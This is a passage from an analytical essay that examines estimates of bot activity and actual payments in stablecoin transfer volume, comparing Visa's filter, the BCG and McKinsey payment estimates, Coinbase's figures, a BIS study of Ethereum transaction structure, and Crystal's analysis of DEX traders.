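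CEX.IO has a commercial interest in crypto trading, though a high bot share makes the industry look bad. Its comparison with card networks is more favorable. Otychenko writes that stablecoin transfers exceeded the combined volume of Visa and Mastercard by 7.68 percent in 2024, but this uses gross volume. Removing 77 percent of that volume leaves stablecoins with only about a quarter of the two card networks' combined total.

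#### Changes over time

Otychenko also reports that bot volume quadrupled from 2023 to 2024, that the bots' share of removed volume rose from 80 to 90 percent, and that adjusted volume doubled. If these comparisons all refer to full years, they imply the following totals:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot volume | $4.8 trillion | $19.1 trillion |
| Other removed volume | $1.2 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
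| Adjusted volume | $3.2 trillion | $6.3 trillion |
| Removed share | 65% | 77% |
| Bot share | 52% | 69% |

Otychenko compiled the figures in January 2025, after Visa had revised its filter, so both years probably use the same rules. If so, the share the filter removed rose by about 12 percentage points, because bot traffic grew faster than everything else. Visa's published readings from 2024 and 2025 appear to show a fall because the first came from the old filter.

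CEX.IO attributed 71 percent of volume in the third quarter of 2025 to bots, 20 percent to organic activity and 9 percent to internal transfers. BeInCrypto reported that the bot share had been 68 percent in the second quarter. It described both quarters' figures as shares of transactions, although CEX.IO's earlier estimate was a share of dollars. BeInCrypto also raised the possibility of wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to make a market look busier.

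CEX.IO estimated that bots made up about 76 percent of transaction volume in the first quarter of 2026. Rolfe's reading from later that year gives the same number, but it measures the share that Visa's filter removed, which includes more than bots. If bots alone made up 76 percent in early 2026, the removed share was probably above 80 percent then. The removed share has therefore not fallen steadily since 2024, even ignoring the changes in the rules.

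#### Differences between coins and blockchains

Most of the bot traffic uses USDC. Otychenko found that USDC made up 70 percent of gross volume in 2024 and over 65 percent of removed volume. USDT made up 25 percent of gross volume but over 68 percent of adjusted volume.

These shares are hard to reconcile. If USDT supplied 68 percent of adjusted volume, all other coins supplied at most 32 percent, or about 7 percent of gross volume. The adjustment must then have removed nearly all of USDC's volume, making USDC at least 81 percent of the removed total. A share of 81 percent technically fits "over 65 percent", but Otychenko may have combined figures from different periods or data providers.

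The pattern was similar in the third quarter of 2025. Derrick's *Retail stablecoin use climbs to ATH, but bots still dominate* reported that USDC accounted for 63 percent of stablecoin volume and that bots generated 80 to 83 percent of USDC volume. Multiplying the two shares suggests that bots moving USDC generated about half of all stablecoin volume.

The filter removed the largest share of stablecoin volume on Solana and Base, over 98 percent in December 2024. Otychenko's summary calls this a 98 percent bot share, but the body of the report separates bots from other removed activity. If bots made up 90 percent of the removed volume on these two chains, as they did overall, their share of total volume would be about 88 percent. It may have been higher, because low fees and fast transactions suit bots, but the report gives no separate figure.

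Otychenko also points to the constant launch of memecoins, tokens usually based on a joke or a passing trend. They made up over 56 percent of trading on Solana's decentralised exchanges that December. Bots can buy new tokens early or exploit price differences, and much of this trading moves USDC.

Filtering changes which blockchains rank highest. Solana became the busiest chain by gross volume in January 2024 but supplied less than 5 percent of adjusted volume. Base overtook Ethereum in gross volume in the last quarter of the year but ranked only sixth by adjusted volume. Tron and Ethereum led the adjusted ranking.

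### What "organic" leaves out

In May 2024, CoinDesk objected that Visa's measure left out trading, which is a large part of why people use crypto. Campbell, the Columbia professor, told the outlet that the measure's narrowness reflected Visa more than stablecoins. He told DL News that he accepted the method for Visa's narrow purpose, but not for measuring total settlement, which includes arbitrage between exchanges and liquidity pools.

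That is a fair account of what the filter can do, but it does not justify Visa's language. Visa's launch post referred to "inorganic activity from bots and other artificially inflationary practices", which makes ordinary automated trading sound like an attempt to inflate the numbers. Some bots harm other users, for example by trading ahead of their orders, but Otychenko notes that bots also have useful functions.

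People also disagree about which activities are organic. Wan, the 21Shares analyst, told DL News that the filter was reasonable for measuring "organic utility", but included trading and DeFi lending as examples of it. Otychenko used "organic" for adjusted volume that included transfers to centralised exchanges. By November 2026, Visa listed flows to and from those exchanges as "non-organic". A customer's deposit at Coinbase would therefore count as organic in CEX.IO's report but not on Visa's dashboard, even though CEX.IO used Visa's data.

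The adjusted total for April 2024 was also too large to represent everyday spending alone. CoinDesk reported that about 25 million monthly users had exchanged almost $150 billion, or about $6,000 each, and a single user may have had several addresses. Visa's filter probably left in a good deal of trading and saving as well as payments.

Ledger Insights also noted that the dashboard misses trades recorded in exchanges' own books. Otychenko put stablecoin trading volume across the market at $25.8 trillion in 2024, almost as much as the gross volume of on-chain transfers. USDT made up about 80 percent of that trading volume on average. CEX.IO's 70 percent is a share of on-chain volume only, so it doesn't measure how much of all stablecoin activity is automated.

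Ledger Insights was right that the dashboard understates the use of USDT in trading, but adding trades from exchanges' books would not make it a better measure of payments. The complaint that Visa made USDC look too important is also weaker under the revised filter, since USDT made up more than two thirds of adjusted volume in CEX.IO's figures for 2024.

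## Estimates that look for payments

Removing bots from stablecoin volume does not show how much of the rest is payments. Two consultancies tried to measure payments more directly in early 2026. Batra and colleagues, at Boston Consulting Group, used Allium's data and put stablecoin payments in 2025 at $350 billion to $550 billion. McKinsey's *Stablecoins in payments*, published in February with data from Artemis, gave about $390 billion. Each estimate is roughly 1 percent of the total volume its consultancy used for comparison. The other 99 percent includes bot activity, but also trading, saving and other things that people do by hand, which both consultancies excluded.

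### BCG's reduction from $62 trillion

BCG's starting total is gross volume, apart from a few obvious anomalies that Batra and colleagues took out beforehand. One was the creation of $300 trillion worth of coins by the issuer Paxos, nearly five times all the other volume that year. They then made two large reductions:

| | 2025 volume | Share of gross |
|---|---|---|
| Gross volume | $62 trillion | 100% |
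| Bots, likely bots and internal transactions | $50 trillion | 81% |
| Intermediary transfers | $7.5 trillion | 12% |
| BCG's adjusted volume | $4.2 trillion | 7% |

Subtraction gives $4.5 trillion, so BCG must have rounded the larger figures. The $300 billion discrepancy is small compared with $62 trillion but nearly as large as the low estimate of payments. It does not affect BCG's payments estimate, because BCG did not calculate payments by subtraction.

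The $50 trillion covers much more than bot volume. "Likely bots" are wallets that exceeded Visa's limits of 1,000 transactions or $10 million in 30 days, whoever ran them. The $50 trillion also includes bridged and synthetic versions of coins, and coins that an issuer has created in advance. BCG gives no separate figure for known bots, so their share of gross volume could be well below 81 percent. The $7.5 trillion comes from counting only the largest transfer in each transaction, which reduces the counted volume of people's swaps as well as bots'.

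### What the $4.2 trillion contains

BCG sorted the remaining volume as follows:

| Category | 2025 volume | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and trading | $1,500 billion | Money that soon comes back, savings, wallet management |
| Unclear | $950 billion | Addresses with too little history or unusual behaviour |
| Within one exchange | $700 billion | Transfers between a centralised exchange's own wallets |
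| Between exchanges and users | $400 billion | Deposits and withdrawals |
| Decentralised exchanges | $100 billion | Swaps, and coins that users place in pools |
| Payments | $350–550 billion | Transfers between different parties for goods or services, and between people |

The categories add up to $4.2 trillion only if payments are at the top of their range. At the bottom, the total is $4.0 trillion.

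Batra and colleagues call the $4.2 trillion "real economic activity" in their summary. But a sixth of it comes from exchanges moving coins between their own wallets, which the same paper describes as mostly economically neutral. Visa's filter removes these transfers.

BCG counted about $400 billion of deposits to exchanges but only $5 billion of withdrawals. Its explanation, that coins usually enter an exchange once and then circulate on its internal books, cannot fully explain the gap. A net inflow of $395 billion in one year is more than all the stablecoins in existence that December, about $307 billion. Coins must have left the exchanges by some route that BCG's adjusted volume does not include.

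Exchanges may have redeemed some of the coins with the issuers, but the filter is probably the bigger reason, since its limits on busy senders remove most withdrawals but few deposits. If so, it classified hundreds of billions of dollars in customer withdrawals from exchanges as "likely bots". The same thing may have happened with decentralised exchanges, where BCG counted $90 billion going in and $10 billion coming out. A person who sells ether for USDC receives the coins from a liquidity pool, and a popular pool is a very busy sender.

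### Inferring purpose from behaviour

To find payments in what was left, BCG and Allium looked at the size and frequency of transfers, how regularly they occurred, whether money flowed both ways, and how many counterparties an address had. They treated steady one-way flows without reversals as a sign of payments. Money that arrived and quickly left again, in irregular amounts and sudden bursts, suggested trading.

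An address that sends about $40,000 to the same recipient at the end of every month, and gets nothing back, looks like a company paying a supplier. If the recipient returned the money two hours later each time, the transfers would look like trading or a short loan. An address that sends moderate sums to hundreds of individuals every month looks like an employer. Small transfers among many different people look like remittances or friends repaying each other. Batra and colleagues checked their results against outside data and discussed them with people in the industry, but they acknowledge that the method is probabilistic.

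When the evidence was ambiguous, BCG classified a transfer as investment and trading or left it in the unclear category, rather than counting it as a payment. The unclear category is about twice the size of the payment estimate, and if a quarter of it were really payments, the estimate would rise by almost $240 billion. BCG also left out payments on exchanges' internal books and about $15 billion of purchases with stablecoin-funded cards. It therefore describes its figures as lower bounds.

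The method can also overcount, so these estimates are not strict lower bounds. BCG defines payments as transfers between "economically distinct parties", but its discussion of business payments includes liquidity pooling and funding between companies in the same group. On a blockchain, a parent company that funds its subsidiary every month looks just like a customer paying a supplier.

### Records from payment companies

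Artemis had earlier tried an approach that relied less on guessing what transfers were for. In *Stablecoin Payments from the Ground Up*, Yim, Van Aken and colleagues (2025) collected monthly records from 20 companies that handle stablecoin payments and estimated the volume of 11 more. Artemis did the work jointly with Castle Island Ventures and Dragonfly, two venture capital firms that invest in the industry. The payment companies knew who their customers were, and usually what kind of payment they were making.

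For the other 11 companies, Artemis estimated how much blockchain traffic belonged to each. Sling, a money transfer app, uses a stablecoin called USDP on Solana. USDP transfers there rose from less than $100,000 a month before Sling's launch to more than $10 million a month afterwards, so Artemis attributed 90 percent of the volume to Sling. For MiniPay, an app on the Celo blockchain, Artemis used a quarterly total that the company had disclosed to calculate that MiniPay accounted for about 1.5 percent of transfers between ordinary addresses on Celo. Such estimates are reasonable but rough, and the one for MiniPay depends on its share staying constant.

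In February 2025, the 31 companies were processing payments at a rate of $72.3 billion a year. Payments between businesses made up about half. Yim and colleagues write that they characterised "approximately one percent" of stablecoin settlement, but $72.3 billion is about 0.3 percent of the $26 trillion a year they give for the whole market.

They also believed that their sample covered most of the stablecoin payments sector. If so, the whole sector was handling less than $145 billion a year in early 2025. BCG's estimate is much higher. Its reported growth of about 60 percent from 2024 to 2025 implies that payments had already reached $220 billion to $340 billion in 2024. Part of the difference must come from people paying each other without a payment company, which the survey could not capture. But BCG's behavioural rules may also count some transfers that aren't payments.

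The survey also shows why a transfer's size is a weak guide to its purpose. Payments between people averaged $26 on Celo and $47 through Sling, while payments between businesses averaged more than $219,000 on both Tron and Ethereum. A size range wide enough to include all these payments would also include a lot of trading.

### Payments sent by software

A company making payments to other businesses at the survey's average of $219,000 would exceed the $10 million limit for bots with its 46th payment in a month. Deel, which handles payroll for other firms, pays more than 10,000 freelancers in stablecoins through the payment company BVNK. Paying each of them once a month in a separate transaction from one wallet would take ten times as many transactions as the limit allows. BCG would have discarded these wages as likely bot activity before looking for payments, unless Allium had labelled the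 wallet and exempted it.

BCG treats regular transfers as evidence of payments, but they are also evidence of automation, because software is good at sending the same amount to the same people every month. Some of BCG's $350 billion to $550 billion must therefore have come from bots, and the paper does not estimate how much.

People also commonly make transfers that aren't payments. About $3.65 trillion, or 87 percent of BCG's adjusted volume, passed its bot filter but was not classed as payments. This includes people depositing coins at an exchange or moving savings to another wallet. Subtracting payments from gross volume therefore doesn't measure the volume that bots sent. The result isn't a reliable upper limit either, because bots also send payments.

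### How far BCG and McKinsey agree

McKinsey compared its $390 billion with reported volumes of "up to $35 trillion", which is little more than half of BCG's starting total for the same year. McKinsey calls such figures raw, but the $35 trillion probably leaves out some stablecoin transfers. It is close to the $33 trillion of gross volume on Visa's dashboard for the 12 months to spring 2025, and that dashboard covered a limited set of coins, whereas Allium tracks more than 1,000. If the figure came from Artemis instead, it had probably already been partly filtered, because the $26 trillion that Yim and colleagues reported in May 2025 excluded "known sources of noise". Even that total included bot activity, and Artemis attributed $1.9 trillion a year of stablecoin volume to MEV.

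The starting total has little effect on the payment estimate because both consultancies looked for transfers that resembled payments. If the data included another $27 trillion of flash loans and arbitrage, and the rules correctly excluded them, the payment estimate would stay the same but make up a smaller share of the total. BCG's estimate is 0.6 to 0.9 percent of $62 trillion, and McKinsey's is 1.1 percent of $35 trillion.

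McKinsey's figure falls within BCG's range, but BCG's range is wide, and the agreement looks weaker in the details. McKinsey's *Stablecoins find their niche* divides the $390 billion by type of payment:

| Payments | BCG | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|
| Between businesses | $150–230 billion | $226 billion |
| Between people | $90–130 billion | $77 billion |
| From people to businesses | $90–130 billion | $76 billion |
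| From businesses to people | $20–60 billion | $11 billion |
| **Total** | **$350–550 billion** | **$390 billion** |

Three of McKinsey's four components are below BCG's ranges, and the fourth is near the top. Their growth rates differ even more. McKinsey reports that payments between businesses rose by 733 percent in a year, which implies about $27 billion in 2024. BCG's growth rate of 65 percent implies $91 billion to $139 billion for that year, at least three times as much.

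The BCG and McKinsey estimates may also cover slightly different periods. BCG added up payments from January to December 2025. McKinsey describes its figure in one place as the volume for 2025 and in another as what people pay in a year "at current usage rates". If McKinsey annualized the pace at the end of 2025, and payments had doubled steadily over the preceding 12 months, the total for 2025 would be about $280 billion, below BCG's range.

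Some details of McKinsey's estimate are also problematic. McKinsey puts stablecoin card spending at $4.5 billion for 2025, although Artemis's own survey had found an annual rate of $13.2 billion that February. BCG, citing Artemis, gives about $18 billion. The three figures are presumably based on different definitions of card spending. McKinsey also estimates that Latin America and Africa each send less than $1 billion of payments a year, while BCG attributes many payments between people to places with unstable currencies or poor access to dollars. Some of those places mainly receive money from abroad, but McKinsey's figures for the two regions still seem very low.

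The agreement on the total is therefore only weak evidence that the total is right. BCG and McKinsey used different data providers, which strengthens the evidence somewhat, but they read the same public ledgers and inferred purpose from similar patterns, so they could easily have made the same mistakes. Schär and colleagues, the researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, point out that nobody can validate filters like these. The two studies make it more likely that payments in 2025 came to hundreds of billions of dollars, rather than tens of billions or several trillion, but they do not establish that the true figure was near $400 billion.

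### BCG's adjusted volume and Visa's

BCG and Visa both use Allium's data, the same two thresholds and the largest-transfer rule. Yet Visa expected its adjusted volume for 2025 to exceed $10 trillion, while BCG's was $4.2 trillion.

Exchange deposits and withdrawals account for much of the gap. They made up 36 percent of Visa's adjusted volume in 2025, or about $3.6 trillion if that share held for the whole year. BCG counted about $0.4 trillion of these transfers. But without any transfers involving centralised exchanges, Visa's total is still about $6.4 trillion and BCG's is about $3.1 trillion.

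BCG probably applied the thresholds more strictly. Visa exempts labelled addresses from them, but BCG describes no such exemption. BCG also treats a wallet as a likely bot if it exceeds a limit in *any* 30 days, which may mean that one busy month excludes the wallet for the whole year. If a company paid out $12 million in January and $1 million in each of the next 11 months, Visa's rolling test would count most of the later $11 million, but excluding the wallet for the whole year would remove all $23 million.

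### Coinbase's screened transfers

*The Always-On Dollar*, an October 2026 report for the exchange Coinbase, counted a much lower total of $891 billion in stablecoin transfers for the third quarter. Haberler's *Stablecoinler kesintisiz transferle öne çıkıyor* (2026), a Turkish news report on the study, describes this as adjusted volume averaging more than $400 million an hour. Visa's dashboard showed $1.1 trillion over 30 days in the reading that Rolfe published in September. At that pace, Visa's quarterly total would be almost four times Coinbase's.

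The most likely reason is a stricter filter. Coinbase's *The State of Crypto* (2025) used Allium's figures, which excluded MEV bots and artificial volume, and reported $717 billion for April 2025. Three months at that rate would come to $2.15 trillion. BitKE's *Over $400 Million in Stablecoins Getting Processed Per Hour* (2026) reports that adjusted quarterly volume in the new study had quadrupled since early 2023. Stablecoin use did not fall by more than half in the year and a half after April 2025, so the two Coinbase reports must be measuring different things.

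BitKE calls the transfers "screened" but does not explain how they were screened. Leaving out exchange deposits and withdrawals would lower the total, but Visa's current rules exclude those too. If Rolfe's figure already reflects those rules, Coinbase must also have removed something that Visa keeps, such as swaps on decentralised exchanges or large investment transfers. Coinbase's total is much closer to BCG's adjusted volume, which averaged $1.05 trillion a quarter in 2025, but it is still not a measure of payments. BCG estimates payments at only $88 billion to $138 billion a quarter, so they would have had to grow more than sixfold within a year to account for everything Coinbase counted.

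Coinbase's report also found that 73 percent of screened transfers in the year to July 2026 took place outside US banking hours. BitKE presents this as evidence of demand for payments around the clock. But if banks are open from nine to five on weekdays, they are closed for 128 of the week's 168 hours, or 76 percent of the time, so transfers spread evenly over the week would produce almost the same result. Customers in Asia or software that runs continuously could create such a pattern.

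## What the structure of Ethereum transactions shows

Visa, BCG and McKinsey all had to make assumptions about who controls an address or how a payer behaves. Schär and colleagues, in their June 2026 study for the Bank for International Settlements, tried to avoid both by classifying stablecoin transactions according to what each one did on the blockchain. They used no labels for people or companies and no limits on how busy an address could be. Their method gives a firmer description of the traffic than the filters do, but it reveals much less about who or what sent it.

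### The case against labels and thresholds

The main objection to the filters is that nobody can validate them without a set of transactions whose purposes are known. For example, if real payers don't behave as BCG's *Payment Methodology* assumes, nobody can detect the mistake from the ledger alone. Schär and colleagues add that results may depend heavily on where a provider sets its thresholds.

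They instead ran their own archive node, a computer that keeps Ethereum's full history, and extracted every transaction of 2025 that moved USDT, USDC or PYUSD, a much smaller dollar stablecoin that Paxos issues for PayPal. These 141 million transactions contained 241 million transfers of the three coins. They produced 593 million log entries in total, including entries for other tokens and for events such as swaps and loans. Anyone with an archive node could repeat the count, but nobody outside Allium can rebuild its labels.

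### Six kinds of transaction

Schär and colleagues put each transaction into one of these categories:

| Category | What the transaction contains |
|---|---|
| Simple Transfer | One stablecoin transfer and no other log entry |
| Multi Transfer | Several stablecoin transfers and no other log entry |
| Exchange | Contact with at least one known exchange contract |
| Lending | Contact with at least one known lending contract |
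| Complex Financial | Contact with both kinds of contract |
| Other | Further log entries, but no contact with a known exchange or lending contract |

Ana's swap from USDC to ether would be an Exchange transaction. A company that pays 200 employees one at a time makes 200 Simple Transfers. If it pays them all in one batch, it makes a single Multi Transfer, as long as the batching contract adds no log entry of its own.

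The researchers used factory contracts to recognise exchanges. An exchange protocol such as Uniswap creates each new liquidity pool through a factory, which keeps a public list of the pools it has created. The researchers combined these lists with the addresses of the main lending contracts, for a total of 555,176 addresses. They also used event signatures, which are codes that identify the type of a log entry. Every contract that follows the standard uses the same code for a transfer, so anyone can check it without trusting a data provider.

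The researchers still had to judge which protocols to include. They compared several outside databases and looked for contracts that produced unusually many log entries. Transactions that use only protocols they missed fall into Other, along with bridges and privately written contracts. According to counts in the paper's appendix, Other holds about 13 million transactions, more than a third of the combined total for Exchange, Lending, Complex Financial and Other.

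### A third of transactions, most of the transfers

Simple Transfers make up 68.4 percent of the transactions but only 40 percent of the transfers. Schär and colleagues call everything else complex:

| | Transactions | Stablecoin transfers | Transfers per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 96.7 million (68.4%) | 96.7 million (40.04%) | 1 |
| Complex | 44.7 million (31.6%) | 144.8 million (59.96%) | 3.2 |
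| **Total** | **141.3 million** | **241.4 million** | **1.7** |

A Simple Transfer contains exactly one transfer by definition, so the 96.7 million transactions of this type account for 96.7 million transfers. The other 144.8 million transfers must come from the complex transactions, which average just over three each. Many researchers start from a list of transfers, and those who treat each one as a separate payment misread about six in ten.

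This is a strong result about the number of transfers, and it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives, but it doesn't mean that 60 percent of transfers are automated. Ana's swap, for example, adds three transfers to the complex total, although she started it herself. The 60 percent also can't be compared with the 76 percent that Visa's filter removed in September 2026, because Visa measures dollars, and Schär and colleagues don't report how many dollars moved in each category.

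### Gas and tips

Gas use largely confirms the categories. A Simple Transfer of USDC used as little as 37,448 gas, while the median Complex Financial transaction in USDC or USDT used roughly 880,000. If Simple Transfers averaged 62,000 gas, the median for the whole sample, they used about 32 percent of all the gas in the data, and the complex third of transactions used the other 68 percent.

Within a category, the three coins need similar amounts of gas, so the differences between them mostly come from what their users do. PYUSD's Simple Transfers use slightly more gas, however. The researchers suspect this is because more of them go to addresses that have never held the coin, and creating a new balance takes extra computation. This pattern could come from new customers or from a company that gives each customer a fresh deposit address.

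Priority fees are a better clue to automation. A priority fee is a tip, set per unit of gas, that a sender adds to the compulsory network fee to get a transaction included sooner. A bot competing for a brief price gap has a strong reason to pay one. After adjusting for the day, the coin and the time of day, Schär and colleagues found that the average tip was 3.5 times as high for Exchange transactions as for Simple Transfers, and 3.1 times as high for Complex Financial transactions.

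The Complex Financial average is misleading because a few very large tips raise it. Among transactions with a tip, the typical Complex Financial tip was 77 percent lower than the typical Simple Transfer tip. Thirty-five percent of Complex Financial transactions had no tip, compared with 16 percent of Exchange transactions and 3.4 percent of the whole sample.

A sender who pays no tip may still be in a hurry. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second way to pay for a place in a block, which is to send money directly to the block builder, the specialist who assembles the block. MEV bots often do this. The mixture of zero tips and a few very large ones therefore looks more like competing bots than people with ordinary wallets, which usually suggest a modest tip. Direct payments also appear on the blockchain, but Schär and colleagues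 did not trace them, so the bots' share can't be calculated from the tips.

A low tip doesn't show that the sender is human either, since a script that sends a batch of payments has no rival to outbid. Tips on Multi Transfers were about 72 percent lower on average than tips on Simple Transfers.

### Working hours and weekends

Schär and colleagues divided each day into three eight-hour windows in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). They assigned the hours from midnight to 8:00 to Asia and the Pacific, the next eight to Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and the last eight to the Americas. The timing of transactions differs considerably by coin:

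| | USDC | USDT | PYUSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Transfers | 33.6 million | 61.9 million | 1.1 million |
| Exchange, Lending, Complex Financial and Other | 21.4 million | 15.8 million | 0.04 million |
| Simple Transfers, American window compared with European | −3.8% | −12.5% | +110% |
| Simple Transfers, Asian window compared with European | −34% | −27% | +29% |
| Simple Transfers, weekend compared with weekday | −24% | −18% | −9% |
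| Exchange transactions, weekend compared with weekday | −13% | −14% | −4% |

USDC shows the clearest signs of automated trading. Excluding Multi Transfers, about 39 percent of its transactions were complex, compared with 20 percent for USDT and 3 percent for PYUSD. Nearly a fifth of all USDC transactions also moved wrapped ether, a form of ether that trades like other tokens. USDC's Exchange transactions were only 5 percent lower in the Asian window than in the European one, whereas its Simple Transfers were 34 percent lower. This fits with software doing more of the trading, although people in different time zones could also keep exchange activity steady because crypto markets never close.

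USDT seems to be used more for plain transfers, and its activity is concentrated in European working hours. This suggests that people and businesses are behind much of it, but they may not approve each transfer by hand, since a company's payroll software also runs on weekdays.

PYUSD's Simple Transfers follow the American day closely. Even the extra activity in the Asian window could come from American customers, since midnight UTC is early evening in New York and late afternoon in California. Few bots seem to trade PYUSD on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges, but its Simple Transfers could still be automated. For example, a company might automatically move coins into storage whenever its customers are active.

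A weekend drop in transactions doesn't rule out bots, because bots that profit from other people's trades have less to do when those people trade less. Complex Financial transactions, which have the clearest signs of MEV in their tips, fell on weekends by 23 percent for USDC and 20 percent for USDT.

Schär and colleagues combined all addresses into hourly totals, which hide whether any particular address is ever inactive. Examining each address separately would be a better test, because people have to stop transacting to sleep. *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) compared 133 addresses run by people with 137 run by bots, and found that gaps in their activity helped to tell them apart.

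### Simple bots and complicated people

In December 2025, scripted Simple Transfers surged on Ethereum. The Fusaka upgrade had made transactions cheaper, and fraudsters used the lower fees for address poisoning. The fraudster creates an address that begins and ends with the same characters as one the victim has used before, then sends the victim a tiny sum from it so that the fake address appears in the victim's transaction history. If the victim later copies that address by mistake when making a payment, the money goes to the fraudster.

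Coin Metrics' *Ethereum’s Post Fusaka Activity Surge* examined 227 million changes in USDC and USDT balances from November 2025 to January 2026 and found that transfers of less than a cent caused 38 percent of them. The busiest sender made nearly 3 million tiny transfers, worth about $5,175 in total, to more than 1 million addresses. A tiny transfer that a fraudster sends in its own transaction has the same structure as a 10 USDC payment from Alice to Bob.

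The number of USDC and USDT transactions below $5 rose from about 50,000 a day to 380,000. At the higher rate, there would have been 11 million such transactions from the upgrade on 3 December to the end of the year, or 8 percent of the BIS sample. Some of the fraudsters' contracts poisoned a dozen or more addresses at once, so not all of these transactions would be Simple Transfers. Still, Coin Metrics is too generous when it takes the transfers above $1 as a sign that most stablecoin activity is organic, because arbitrage bots also move more than a dollar.

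Sorting Ethereum transfers by whether each end is a smart contract or an account with a private key doesn't reliably separate people from bots, because scripts use private keys too. Mukhia, Rai and colleagues (2026) sorted 370 million USDT and USDC transfers this way in *Scaling laws of Stablecoin Transactions*. Transfers between two accounts with keys made up 60 percent of the total for USDT and 38 percent for USDC, which agrees with the BIS finding that USDC is more involved with contracts. The number of transfers between two accounts with keys rose from 36 million in the 15 weeks before 7 November 2025 to 74 million in the 15 weeks after, and address poisoning probably explains part of the increase.

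People can make complex transactions without noticing. Some wallets are smart contracts, and a service called a paymaster can cover their network fees. The contracts that run these wallets add their own log entries, so even an ordinary payment from such a wallet can't count as a Simple Transfer. Schär and colleagues found that these contracts were among those that appeared most often alongside USDT.

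The bot share could therefore be higher or lower than the complex share. In principle, scripts could have sent all 96.7 million Simple Transfers while people started every complex transaction, or the reverse.

Schär and colleagues call Simple Transfers "plain peer-to-peer payments" and use them to isolate "genuine payment usage", though they do not claim to count bots. They criticise others for this kind of assumption. An exchange's sweep of a customer's deposit can also be a Simple Transfer.

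Their data also omit failed transactions, which leave no recorded transfers, so the sample would not include a bot like the gap-hunter in the imaginary day described earlier.

### Finding one purpose from structure

A more detailed look at a transaction's structure can sometimes show what it was for. Khayam, Kolli and colleagues (2026), in *If It Walks Like an Arbitrage*, note that the same token movements can be a trade, a repayment, a withdrawal or an attack. To distinguish these cases, they examined both the transfers and the order in which contracts called one another. Their program looks for a loop in which an account sends out an asset and gets more of the same asset back within one transaction.

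The analysis flagged 790,593 transactions in 220,000 Ethereum blocks from 31 October to 1 December 2025. Of these, 469,801 were confirmed arbitrages that made a profit, and 245,497 completed the loop of trades but lost money after gas fees. The researchers checked 200 of the confirmed cases by hand and found no errors. Since price gaps last only seconds, software almost certainly sent nearly all of these transactions.

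The flagged transactions average 3.6 per block. The BIS sample averaged 54 stablecoin transactions per block over the year, so the flagged transactions would make up only about 7 percent of stablecoin transactions even if all of them had moved a stablecoin. Bots may account for far more, because this method finds only arbitrage that begins and ends within a single on-chain transaction.

A bot can also buy ether on a decentralised exchange and sell it on Binance. Binance records the sale only in its own books, and the purchase looks like any other swap. Zhang and colleagues found 322 streams of transactions that appeared to belong to strategies of this kind. These streams supplied 23 percent of block builders' trading-related revenue between September 2023 and August 2025. To find them, the researchers labelled 210 streams by hand and trained a classifier on features such as how many addresses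 used a contract and how often each one traded. The classifier was right about 92 percent of the time, but it needed both labels and assumptions about behaviour.

### Other blockchains

The BIS results cover only Ethereum, where fees have historically been high enough to discourage some kinds of bot. Most stablecoin volume can be on other blockchains. Dune, a blockchain data company, counted $10 trillion of stablecoin transfers in one January, $5.9 trillion of it on Base.

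The same coin can also have different uses on different chains. Dune's *A Behavioral Map of Stablecoins* reports that ordinary wallets hold about 57 percent of the USDC on Ethereum, while a single exchange, Coinbase, holds about 56 percent of the USDC on Base. Schär and colleagues chose one chain so that differences between networks would not distort their comparison of coins, but the complex share on Base, Solana or Tron could be far from the 31.6 percent they found on Ethereum.

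## Sorting traders on decentralised exchanges by behaviour

Schär and colleagues classified transactions without identifying the addresses that sent them. Crystal Intelligence, which sells blockchain monitoring, classified the addresses instead. In *Who actually trades stablecoins on a DEX*, Curtis (2026) analysed trades on decentralised exchanges (DEXs) from January 2025 to June 2026 and concluded that machines accounted for about 65 percent of stablecoin volume there. This study comes closer than any other on stablecoins to identifying which addresses are bots. But the result may depend on how Crystal treats services that trade on behalf of other people, which Curtis does not explain clearly.

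### How Crystal recognises a machine

Crystal looks at each address's number of trades, active days per month, number of venues and trade sizes. Machines trade on 26 to 28 days a month across six to 14 venues, while individuals trade on two or three days across one or two venues. Curtis stresses that "bot" describes the method, not the owner, who could be a large trading firm or one person with a laptop.

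The article gives no formal cut-offs, but it seems to classify addresses mainly by number of trades. Curtis counts about 7,200 machine addresses on Ethereum-compatible chains in June 2026, and gives the same figure for addresses that traded more than 2,000 times in the month. If 2,000 trades is the cut-off, the contrast in active days is weak evidence of automation, because an address that trades that often will almost inevitably trade on most days. The machine addresses made 63 percent of the volume and two thirds of the trades, so their average trade was only slightly smaller than everyone else's, and trade size hardly separates the groups.

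Two thousand trades a month is about 67 a day, which is a reasonable sign of automation if a single person or firm controls the address, but this threshold would miss slower bots. *Demystifying Solana Bots* (Zheng, Lo and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 top-ranked addresses of Trojan, a service that automates trading through the messaging app Telegram. The median address made 1,366 transactions in October 2025, so a threshold of 2,000 would miss more than half of them. For SolanaMevBot, an arbitrage service, the top 100 ranged from 5 transactions to 6.7 million. Missing the slower bots affects a count of bots more than an estimate of their share of volume.

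A bot can also trade on only a few venues. *Quantifying Observable High-Frequency Swapping on Arbitrum* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an address on Arbitrum, a low-fee chain built on top of Ethereum, that made 127,296 swaps in one pool in 2023, nearly half of the pool's swaps over the same period.

### A few thousand addresses

Trading is extremely concentrated. These are Crystal's figures for Ethereum-compatible chains in June 2026, with the middle row found by subtraction:

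| Group | Addresses | Share of addresses | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 7,200 | 0.17% | 63% |
| Active traders | about 250,000 | about 6% | about 30% |
| Individuals | about 4 million | 94% | 7% |

On Solana, 224 addresses accounted for 58 percent of the volume. Wintermute, a market maker, was the second-largest stablecoin trader on both Solana and the Ethereum-compatible chains, where it traded more than $13 billion a month.

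*Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 months of arbitrage between centralised exchanges and DEXs on Ethereum. Wintermute was among the leaders throughout, and three trading operations captured 90 percent of the arbitrage volume in the first quarter of 2025. There are probably fewer owners than addresses. Chen and colleagues found that three busy addresses on Arbitrum had sent each other money 23 times, including tiny sums that look like test transfers.

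The active traders in the middle make it hard to give a single bot share. They include people who move coins around to earn interest, but Curtis gives no estimate of how many use software. If they all did, the automated share on these chains would be 93 percent instead of 63.

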